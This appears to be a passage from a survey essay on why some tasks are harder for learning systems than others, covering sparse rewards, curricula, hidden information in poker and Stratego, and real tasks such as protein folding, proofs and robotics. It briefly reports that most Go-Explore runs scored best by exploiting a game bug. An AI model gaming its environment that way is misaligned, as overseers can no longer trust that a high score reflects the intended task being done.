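This is zero at h = 1, 31.5v at h = 128 and 63.5v at h = 256. Once h is large, doubling it roughly doubles the noise. Hilton and colleagues show that the variance of the whole gradient has the same form. One part belongs to the task itself and doesn't depend on h, and the other is proportional to h + 1/h − 2. A learner can cancel out c times as much variance by averaging over c times as many samples, so the number of samples it needs should be

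a + b × h,

where a and b depend on the model and the target level of performance.

The number of interactions needed to get 99% of the digits right followed this line closely. The fit was worse for large models and short horizons, where the number at first even fell as h rose, probably because of poorly chosen training settings. The intercept, a, matters in practice. While it dominates, a task can get several times longer at almost no extra cost, and only later does the cost rise in proportion to length. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether any realistic task is long enough to have reached that second stage. (Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model, which a later section covers, assumes simple proportionality.)

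Differences between domains were far larger. The compute-efficient amount of training is the point beyond which compute is better spent on a larger model. For a model of a given size, this amount was about 2,000 times greater on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 than on the digits with h = 1. Earlier research on generative models found a gap of only about 20 times between small images and text.

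Longer delays between actions and rewards are a plausible reason for the 2,000-fold gap. But Dota 2 differs from labelling digits in almost every other way too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from length. Hilton and colleagues also suggest that the delays that matter may lengthen during training, as the learner moves on to skills with slower feedback.

The researchers warn that the straight line also has a limited scope. The steps in the digit task are independent, so the learner never needs to explore. Even a random guess is right one time in ten, and the next digit arrives regardless of the guess.

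### Montezuma's Revenge

Exploration is the main obstacle in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and on to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts this route at about 70 decisions. With 18 joystick actions, there are 18^70, or about 10^88, sequences of that length. Many of them reach the key, because the timing doesn't have to be perfect, but a player choosing actions at random almost always dies first.

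DQN, the deep learner from the Atari experiments described earlier, scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). The number of states can't explain this, since its upper limit is the same for nearly all Atari games.

The first real progress came from rewarding novelty. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and another trained to predict its output. The prediction error is larger on new screens than on those the learner has seen often, so it can serve as a bonus for reaching somewhere new. With this bonus, a learner became the first to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally finished the first level.

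In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen instead removed most of the exploration. The learner starts near the end of one recorded human game. Each time it can do as well as the human from its starting point, that point moves back a little, until it reaches the beginning of the game. This is a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks from easy to hard.

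A combination lock shows why working backwards helps so much. With 3 actions and 50 steps, a learner that starts from the beginning may need about 10^25 steps, as the previous section explained. If it can start one step from the end, it finds the last action in at most three attempts. It then starts two steps from the end, where it has only one new action to find. The whole lock takes at most 150 attempts, with a total of

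3 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 3,825 steps.

Training from the demonstration still took about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play. The policy usually matched the human's score when the game began with a short random delay, but it averaged only about 10,000 points in a test that added randomness throughout. So even when an agent is shown a path through the game, it needs a lot of training to learn to follow it reliably.

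A learner can also find the path without a human. In *Go-Explore* (2019), Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues saved the situations their program had reached, restored one of them and explored at random from there, so random play only had to get a little further each time. In a deterministic version of the game, 57 of 100 runs had finished the first level after 1.2 billion frames, but 51 of those runs did best by exploiting a bug. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version of the program, with some built-in knowledge of the game, beat the human record of 1.2 million points. The researchers first had to fix an error that turned any score above a million into a large negative reward.

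*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) took this idea further with a program that runs many copies of the game at once. The program takes mostly random actions in each copy for a few steps. If the player dies in one copy, that copy restarts from the best survivor, which is the one with the most points or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar situation. After 400 million frames, twice as many as DQN had when it scored 0, the average run had found a way to earn about 98,000 points. Exploration failed without the preference for unfamiliar situations.

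Mhammedi and Cohan then used the best games from ten runs as demonstrations and trained backwards from them. The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points even with random disturbances to the controls, compared with 43,791 for the version of Go-Explore without knowledge of the game and 8,152 for Burda and colleagues' method. Learning these policies took far more frames than exploring had, even though exploration was what had made Montezuma's Revenge seem nearly impossible.

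This method relies on restoring saved states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible in the real world. Using it, Mhammedi and Cohan produced policies that averaged about 102,000 points in the Atari game Pitfall!. Lintunen and Machado trained an agent called Wayfarer without saved states, in one continuous stream of play. Neither Wayfarer nor the other agents they compared it with ever averaged above zero in the game.

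Wayfarer shortens the task in another way, by learning skills that last many steps and choosing each one as a single decision. To find useful skills, it learns a map that places screens close together if they occur close together in time. It then trains each skill to travel as far as possible in one direction on the map. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a handful of skills can replace the 70 decisions. In Private Eye, a detective game, after 6% of training, a single skill led to a key item about 600 correct decisions away.

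In principle, such skills ease both difficulties of a longer task, because the agent reaches distant places sooner and the credit is divided among fewer decisions. Lintunen and Machado tried to separate the two effects by testing a version that uses skills only to explore. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. That fits their explanation, but this version also explored differently, and when they kept the exploration method the same, the benefit looked slight. Across ten hard Atari games, Wayfarer's median score was 69% of the human level, on a scale where random play scores zero.

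### Generals.io: the same game from closer up

Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. Each player starts from one cell, called a general, builds up an army and wins by capturing the opponent's general, which is hidden at first. Straka and colleagues, whose fast simulator was described earlier, gave their learner a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other rewards.

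In the full game, the generals start at least 17 steps apart. Straka and colleagues report that training from this distance failed because players who move at random rarely capture a general, and a game that reaches 2,048 turns ends with a reward of zero. So they began with the generals 2–6 steps apart, where even random play often produces a winner. When the learner won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player, they increased the distance to 4–8 steps, then 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28.

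After seven days on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 and led the public rankings for ten weeks in a row.

The rules, the boards and the 4,761 possible choices per turn on the largest board were the same at every stage. Moving the generals closer together changes the number of starting layouts by a small factor at most. So a measure of formal size would give almost the same figure for the version that a beginner could learn from and the one that it couldn't. Nor did the full game become short. Self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, and the single reward at the end was still enough once the learner knew how to finish a game. (The study doesn't include a full-length run without the curriculum, so it shows that the curriculum was sufficient but not how long training would have taken without it.)

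Straka and colleagues also measured the effect of denser rewards. They trained eight programs with the curriculum, four with the win-or-loss reward alone and four with an extra reward for gaining land and troops relative to the opponent. The extra reward was potential-based, meaning the learner loses exactly as much when its advantage shrinks as it gains when the advantage grows by the same amount, so it can't come out ahead by collecting the bonus instead of winning.

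After 24 hours, the programs with the extra reward were about 150 Elo points ahead. After 48 hours the lead was about 90 points, and in two of the four pairs it had disappeared. Since the curriculum had already solved the exploration problem, denser rewards only made learning faster. Without a curriculum, denser rewards might have determined whether the programs learned at all, but the experiment didn't test that.

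### Sparse rewards in AlphaZero-style training

AlphaZero gets just one reward per game, yet it learned Go starting from random play. Self-play largely solves the exploration problem in board games like Go and Othello, because the game soon ends and one side usually wins, however badly both play. The opponent is also always about as good as the learner, so the learner has a realistic chance of winning. The remaining problem is credit assignment, or working out which moves affected the result, and tree search helps with that by comparing moves directly.

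Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, tested whether denser feedback still helps. They scored Othello positions with seven rules of thumb, such as holding corners and having many legal moves, and counted how many rounds of training a program needed to win 75% of its games against the strongest setting they used for Edax, an expert Othello program. Adding the scores to the search made training slightly slower. Training the network to also predict the scores helped a little, though not always. Only the two together consistently beat ordinary training, and their advantage shrank as the program searched more positions per move. Boeckx and Neyt think a deeper search finds good strategies without such hints. That fits the view that search can partly replace dense rewards, though these are early results from a single game.

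The moves furthest from the final reward still seem to be the hardest to learn. Kong and colleagues used AlphaZero's method to train a program on Connect Four and checked every move against a perfect solver. The program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games, and the first came on average within the first two moves. Adding training on the solver's answers raised the share of best moves to 84.9% and delayed the first mistake by about four moves. In their experiments with rectangular Chomp, discussed earlier in connection with Nim, the program also played consistently well only near the end. The delay before the reward may not be the only reason, because choosing correctly in the opening also requires looking furthest ahead.

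### How many steps should a language-model agent get?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, which complete tasks by calling software tools. The reward is often sparse, with 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Developers also have to choose a limit on the number of calls in each attempt.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, trained agents with limits from 10 to 80 calls. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated shopping, payment, music and email apps, a model with 7 billion parameters solved about 17% of tasks within eight attempts when the limit was 10, and about 60% when it was 30. Limits between 30 and 60 gave about the same result, while the cost of an attempt kept rising in proportion to its length. (The paper's table of final results gives only 49% for a limit of 50, so the plateau may not be quite that flat.)

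A high limit can also do harm. On a second set of tasks, involving calls to software functions, the same model averaged 67% with a limit of 15 and 60% with a limit of 50, and training with the higher limit was unstable. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents that began training with a high limit fell into repetitive, unproductive actions.

Their own method sets the limit on calls according to what the agent can already do. It takes the number of calls that 90% of recent successful attempts stayed within, adds ten, and gradually moves the limit towards the result. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this method had an average success rate of 78% on AppWorld, compared with 66% for a fixed limit of 50 calls and 68% for a limit that rose on a preset schedule.

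These experiments vary how long an agent may try, not how long the task is, so they don't show how difficulty grows with length. They also count tool calls, whereas METR's time horizon measures a skilled person's working time. But they do show why such agents can learn from sparse rewards, because the 7-billion-parameter model already completed about 2% of AppWorld tasks (one success in every 48 attempts) before this training. An agent that picked ten of AppWorld's 457 functions at random would face more than 10^26 possible sequences, even before choosing what to enter in each call.

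### From exponential to linear growth

The amount of training a task needs grows roughly in proportion to its length when the learner gets useful feedback at every stage, and exponentially when the learner has to get through many stages by luck before getting any. The effective horizon captures this difference.

Denser rewards, curricula, demonstrations and saved states can all make difficulty grow linearly rather than exponentially with task length, because each lets the learner work on one stage at a time. To add rewards, a designer has to know what progress looks like, and a badly chosen reward can hold the learner back, as happened with DQN in the Pac-Man experiments. A curriculum needs easier versions of the task that teach the right skills, and a demonstration needs a person or program that has already succeeded.

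Pretraining instead raises the chance of getting through each stage. In the ten-stage game with a reward only at the end, raising that chance from 10% to 90% cuts the expected number of attempts before the first success from 10^10 to about 3. The expected number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of stages. At 90% per stage, the learner would need about 38,000 attempts for 100 stages and more than a billion for 200.

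A curriculum can then build on pretraining. The 14-billion-parameter model completed 18% of AppWorld tasks before Zhang and colleagues trained it and 78% afterwards. Suppose it had to complete ten such tasks in a row to earn a reward, with the same chance of success on each. Before that training, it would succeed about once in 28 million attempts, too rarely to learn from. Afterwards, it would succeed about once in 12.

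## How much harder does hidden information make a task?

Hidden information can make a task much harder to learn, but the number of hidden possibilities poorly predicts how much harder. The search methods that work in chess and Go fail when information is hidden, and for years the methods that replaced them worked only in games with very little hidden information, such as poker. Stratego has far more, yet once researchers found a suitable method, they spent only a few thousand dollars training a program that beat the game's most decorated player.

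### Why a strong hand needs bluffs

In one card game, two players each put one chip in the pot. One player, the caller, always holds a king. The other, the bettor, gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and only the bettor sees which. The bettor can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet another chip. After a bet, the caller can either fold and lose one chip or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

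The bettor should always bet with an ace. The table shows the results of bluffing with the queen at different rates, if the caller responds well.

| Bluffs with a queen | Caller's response | Average result with an ace | Average result with a queen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always folds | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| One time in three | Calls two times in three | +1.67 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Always | Always calls | +2 | −2 | 0 |

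If the bettor bluffs with one queen in three, three bets in four come from aces. The caller risks one chip to win three, so calling breaks even. Bluffing doesn't improve the queen's own result, because the queen loses one chip on average whether the bettor bluffs or not. Bluffing helps by making the caller willing to call when the bettor has an ace. The value of betting an ace therefore depends on what the bettor would have done with a queen.

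Hidden information defeats AlphaZero's kind of search, which relies on each position having a fixed value. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. All three moves are then worth zero, so the program might always choose rock, and an opponent who notices can beat it by always choosing paper.

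Hidden information also prevents a program from analysing one part of a game separately from the rest. In an example from *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), one player sees how a coin landed and either sells it or lets the opponent guess. When heads sells for more than tails, a player with heads is more inclined to sell, so the opponent should guess heads only 25% of the time. If the two prices are swapped, the opponent should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing game itself is the same.

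### How poker programs coped

One solution is to redefine the state. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) describes a "public belief state", which replaces the actual cards with a probability for every hand each player might hold. In Texas hold'em, that means 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 probabilities per player. The program works out what to do with every possible hand, then plays the one it has.

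*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Earlier programs had simplified the game from 10^160 decision points to about 10^14 by treating similar situations as identical, which left large weaknesses in their play. A simple program designed to exploit those weaknesses could win more than four times as much from these programs as from a player who folded every hand.

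DeepStack instead computes a new strategy each time it has to act. It tracks the probability that it would have reached this point with each of its possible hands, and a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each of theirs. It then looks for a strategy for the next part of the game that keeps the opponent within those limits. Where its lookahead stops, a neural network takes the probabilities of both players' possible hands and estimates the value of each hand.

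Training that network took a lot of computation because another program first had to solve each poker situation used as an example. Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million situations for the third round of betting, which took over 175 core-years, and a million for the second round, which took half a GPU-year. DeepStack then played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizeable margin.

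Libratus, which also beat top professionals in 2017, avoided having to value unfinished hands by following a simplified, precomputed strategy until the game was close enough to its end for a search to cover everything that remained. Computing its strategies took about 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six* reports that the computation took two months.

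Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six players, also starts from a simplified strategy but can stop its search early. Where the search stops, each player can choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the strategy computed in advance, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. If the search tested a one-sided strategy, such as always playing rock, the simulated opponents could switch to one that punished it. Pluribus therefore doesn't need a network that can value every combination of beliefs. Computing its initial strategy took 12,400 core hours and cost about $144. Pluribus beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands.

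Pluribus needed about 1,200 times fewer core hours than Libratus, and the gap is larger in the FLOP estimates quoted earlier. Yet a player with five opponents faces about 10^15 combinations of hidden hands, compared with 1,225 for a player with one opponent. The reduction in computation came mainly from a better method.

All three programs still consider every hand a player might hold, so the computation they need grows with the number of hands. In Stratego, the equivalent of a hand is an arrangement of a player's 40 pieces, and there are over 10^33 of these. A computer that checked a billion arrangements per second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to check them all.

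### DeepNash does without the list

DeepMind's DeepNash avoids the problem by not estimating the opponent's pieces. A neural network takes the visible board, its own pieces and recent moves, and gives a probability for each action. The program searches ahead only in a two-step check for obvious blunders.

Hidden information also makes training unstable. If a program playing rock-paper-scissors against itself starts to favour rock, it will learn to favour paper, then scissors, then rock again. To stop such cycles, Perolat and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the program chose an action more often than a reference policy would. The penalty was

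η × ln(current probability / reference probability),

with η set to 0.2. Doubling an action's probability therefore costs 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14, where a win is worth 1. The opponent faces the same penalty. In theory, training then settles on a single policy, which becomes the next reference, and repeating the process leads towards a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

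DeepNash trained for 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in the site's rankings. In DeepMind's announcement, Perolat and colleagues called Stratego "mastered". They also wrote that the game was too large for tree search and that modelling the opponent's pieces would be "ineffective, if not impossible" early in a game.

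### Ataraxos brings search back

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced Ataraxos, which does both, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025). They published an expanded version in 2026 as *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who knew that the program would not adapt and could look for weaknesses over 20 games. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 World Championship. At the 2023 event, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer, beat it. Sokota and colleagues argue that DeepNash's result on Gravon overstated its strength, since most strong players had left the site and those who remained didn't know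 they were facing a program. They have an interest in the comparison, but the championship results support their argument.

Their most important change was to the training. Ataraxos is also penalized for straying from a reference policy, but its reference for moves is always to pick a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Over roughly 42,000 rounds of training, the researchers cut the penalty's weight by a factor of about 24 and the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, by a factor of 20. The strong penalty early on keeps large updates from setting off cycles. As the updates get smaller, a weaker penalty is enough, and the program can move further from random play. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

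Ataraxos also learns only from the moves whose results differed most from its predictions, which make up at most a quarter of all moves. This made each training round about 2.5 times faster and, to the researchers' surprise, reduced the number of games needed. Straka and colleagues report that a similar filter halved the computation per training round in Generals.io.

After this training, a second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, which record what those pieces actually were. It guesses one piece at a time, based partly on its previous guesses, so the program can draw plausible arrangements without listing them all. A sample is enough for the same reason that an opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Its accuracy depends on how much the answers vary, not on the size of the population.

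Before each move, Ataraxos plays out about 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, divided among its legal moves. With 20 legal moves, it samples around 50 arrangements of the opponent's pieces. It averages the predicted results for each move and uses them to adjust its move probabilities, with one more update of the kind used in training, applied only to the current decision. Always playing the move with the best average would make it predictable. If two moves start out equally likely and one averages 0.02 higher, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, that move becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other.

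The search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo points. When the researchers replaced the learned guesses about hidden pieces with ones that assumed random play, the rating was 2,148, though the margins of error overlap slightly. Removing the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained policy lowered the rating to 1,733, far below the 2,095 the program reached without any search.

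### The same game for hundreds of times less

Stratego's rules, positions and hidden pieces were the same for both programs, so none of these measures can explain the difference in cost.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34 |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion | 100–200 |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days | – |
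| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 | roughly 400–600 |

The ratio for games is the most reliable because it follows from the training settings in the two papers. The cost estimate for DeepNash is less certain because it relies on recent cloud prices and on one developer's memory of how long the training took and which chips it used.

Part of the saving came from a simulator Sokota and colleagues wrote, which runs on the GPU and updates millions of boards per second. But a faster simulator only reduces the computing time per game, so it can't explain why Ataraxos needed 34 times fewer games than DeepNash and still became stronger. The two programs have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

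### Does hiding more make a game cost more?

Sokota and colleagues applied the same approach to three other games. Barrage is a short form of Stratego with eight pieces a side instead of 40. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, two players team up against a third, and each side tries to get rid of its cards first.

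The paper gives more than 5 × 10^27 deals for five-player Hanabi and 3 × 10^24 for dou dizhu, but a player can rule out most of these by looking at the visible cards. For a fairer comparison, the table gives an upper limit on the number of arrangements of pieces or dealt cards that one player can't tell apart at the start. It leaves out the order of the deck.

| Game | Hidden arrangements | Training | Result |
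|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | about 10^33 | 128 H100-days | Beat the most decorated player 15–1, with 4 draws |
| Dou dizhu | 2 × 10^9 | 9 H100-days | Beat the best earlier programs |
| Hanabi (two players) | 1.5 × 10^8 | 3 L40-days | Record average score, 24.65 out of 25 |
| Barrage | 40,320 | 50 H100-days | Beat three of the top four players |

The closest comparison is between two forms of Stratego, classic and Barrage. Classic Stratego has more than 10^28 times as many hidden arrangements, but its training took only 2.6 times as much computing. Even that difference may have other causes, since Barrage games are shorter and the Barrage program used a smaller network.

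Barrage hides the least of the four games, yet it took over five times as much computing as dou dizhu. It was also harder to dominate, with the program winning 122 games, losing 64 and drawing 14 across four 50-game matches. Sokota and colleagues say that Barrage involves more risk and bluffing than the classic game, which makes individual results more random.

These comparisons are imprecise because the L40 is a slower chip than the H100, the standards of success differ, and the researchers chose how long to train each program instead of finding the minimum training needed. Four games are also too few to establish a general rule. But if the computing used rose even roughly in proportion to the number of hidden arrangements, the pattern would still be visible despite these limits.

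It also isn't clear that Stratego was harder to learn than Go, where nothing is hidden. Ataraxos made about 208 billion moves in training, with roughly one network evaluation for each. By the earlier estimate, AlphaZero needed about 3.5 trillion evaluations for Go, because it searched before every move. The comparison suggests that hidden pieces didn't make Stratego impractical to learn, but it doesn't show that Stratego is easier than Go, because Ataraxos came eight years later and used better methods.

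### When theory says hidden information is manageable

Theorists study hidden information mostly in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), tasks in which a single learner must act without seeing the full state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even when the rules are known and the task has a fixed length. If the learner must also learn the rules, the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

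Suppose the combination lock from earlier has 50 steps with 3 possible actions at each, and a light that turns red as soon as the learner makes a mistake and is green otherwise. The learner can then find the right actions one at a time, in at most 3 × 50 = 150 attempts. Without the light, it needs about 3.6 × 10^23 attempts for an even chance of success. The lock has only about 100 states either way, since a state is just the current step and whether the learner has made a mistake.

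Now suppose the light shows the right colour only 60% of the time. The learner can try each action 500 times and go by the majority. That takes at most 3 × 50 × 500 = 75,000 attempts, with less than a 1% chance of any error. Even a very unreliable signal therefore gives most of the benefit of a perfect one. If the light is right only 50% of the time, it carries no information, and the task is as hard as it is without the light.

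Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call a task "weakly revealing" if different mixtures of hidden states always lead to measurably different observations. They proved that the number of attempts needed to learn such a task grows polynomially (as a fixed power of the task's size) rather than exponentially. Their algorithm keeps every model of the task that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, acts on whichever predicts the highest reward, and uses the outcome to rule out more models.

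*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) covered tasks with at least as many possible observations as hidden states. Liu and colleagues later extended the guarantee to tasks with fewer observations than states, where the learner has to combine several consecutive observations. Their result limits how many attempts the learner needs, but not the computing needed to process them, which could still be enormous.

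Play in Stratego also keeps revealing information. A battle exposes both pieces, and a piece that moves can't be a bomb or the flag. But the theorem doesn't apply directly, because a Stratego opponent also adapts and bluffs. Its upper limit on the number of attempts needed also grows with the number of hidden states, so for a game with about 10^115 positions, the limit would be far more attempts than any program could make. The theorem helps explain why hidden information needn't make learning hopeless, but it gives no useful estimate of how much training Stratego should take.

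## Does formal size say anything about real tasks?

Formal size is a very poor predictor of how hard a real task is to learn. AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins and prove famous theorems, although both tasks have far more possibilities than Go. Yet robots have struggled with chores that a child can do. Real tasks also have no rules that define what counts as a state, so the size of a task depends on how the person measuring it defines one.

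### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Levinthal (1969) counted 450 variable angles, including 300 rotations, in a chain of 150 amino acids. Ten settings for each rotation give 10^300 possible shapes, the number usually quoted from Levinthal's work.

Levinthal argued that proteins can't fold by trying shapes at random, because they fold quickly and a random search would take longer than the age of the universe. If each of the 300 rotations could settle independently, trying 10 positions for each would take only 3,000 trials. Real rotations affect one another, but the forces within the chain still steer it towards its final shape.

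According to Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, DeepMind began working on protein structure prediction right after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in 2016. Simulating the physics was impractical even for moderate-sized proteins. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, instead uses known structures and the evolutionary record.

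The program looks up related proteins and lines up their sequences. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so the alignment contains clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates each entry using the entries that link both amino acids to a third, because if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. A final module turns the table into coordinates, and the network feeds the result back in to refine it.

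Experimenters had already determined the structures of about 100,000 proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on those published by April 2018 and on an earlier version's high-confidence predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. The largest database it used for alignments covers 2.2 billion sequences. Training ran for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, or about 34,000 core-hours. AlphaZero's Go training took about 170,000 TPU-hours, though on different chips.

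In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. But the small amount of computing used for training doesn't include the work of producing the data. Each known structure took months or years of laboratory work. Even at three months each, 100,000 structures would take 25,000 years.

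Size also doesn't predict well which individual proteins are harder. Counting shapes as before, ORF8, a coronavirus protein with 106 amino acids, has 10^212 possible shapes, and LmrP, a protein with 408, has 10^816. Yet AlphaFold 2 found LmrP's structure within the first few layers of the network, but kept rearranging ORF8 through nearly all of them. The number of known related proteins mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply when the alignment of their sequences had fewer than about 30 entries, while going beyond 100 added little.

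A protein's length does predict running time, which rises 210-fold, from 0.6 minutes for 256 amino acids to 2.1 hours for 2,500. The number of possible shapes rises far more, from 10^512 to 10^5,000.

Rothman wrote in 2023 that every lab he knew was using AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it, so Levinthal's question about folding is still a separate problem. AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other chains.

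### Mathematical proof

Proofs can be any length, so the number of possible proofs is unlimited. Even 100 sensible options at each of 1,000 steps would give 100^1,000 = 10^2,000 sequences, compared with 10^360 for Go.

AI systems nevertheless solved several famous open problems in 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions that OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

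Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent.

Such a large search is useful only if something can pick out the rare success. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked. Checking is usually fast, even when the proof took a long time to find, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

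The checker can also verify parts of a proof separately, so an agent can prove one intermediate result at a time, like a learner that earns a point for each stage of a game, instead of having to get the whole proof right in one attempt.

Someone still has to choose the intermediate results, and the checker can't determine whether a true statement is useful. Pretraining helps because a model trained on a large body of published mathematics can suggest techniques that worked on similar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well.

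The 880,000 agent-hours don't include pretraining or the human mathematics behind the proof. How much human work the proof drew on is also disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A list of proved theorems also doesn't show how often attempts succeed, since failed attempts on other problems rarely make the news.

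### Robots and cars

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to play checkers like an adult than to perceive and move like a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how much work they involve, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult.

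OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) shows that state-space size can be a poor guide to what is hard to learn. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 positions, but a standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The neural network only had to learn to turn them with a robot hand, which took about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Even then, it solved the hardest scrambles in only 20% of attempts.

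The hand also has a large formal size. Its 20 motorised joints have 11 settings each, which gives 11^20, or about 7 × 10^20, possible actions at every step. But most of those actions are slight variations on one another. The bigger problem was that the simulated hand didn't behave exactly like the real one. Friction, contact and soft materials are hard to model, and a policy can come to rely on a simulator's mistakes. OpenAI constantly varied the simulated physics so that the policy couldn't depend on any one version.

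Practising on real robots avoids the problem, but each hour of experience takes an hour to collect. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in around 100 homes to train its 2025 model, π0.5, to do household chores. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. The model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably. Later that year, the company reported that practice on real robots, while people corrected their mistakes, had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks.

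Another company, Generalist, announced in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of manipulation data. That is about 31 years, or roughly 1/400 of the simulated practice used to train the Rubik's cube hand.

Errors are also harder to undo in physical tasks. An agent writing a proof can retry a failed step, but a robot that breaks a glass can't restore it. If a robot gets each of 100 movements right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes the whole series only 37% of the time.

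Driving has few controls, essentially a steering wheel and two pedals, but mistakes can kill. Rare mistakes also take a long time to measure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car exactly that safe would have a probability of

e^(−1.09 × miles / 100,000,000)

of causing no deaths over a given distance. This falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers.

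Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company's researchers calculated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. So driving was learnable, at least in the cities where Waymo operated, but only after many years of development and extensive driving on real roads.

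### Small puzzles with unstated rules

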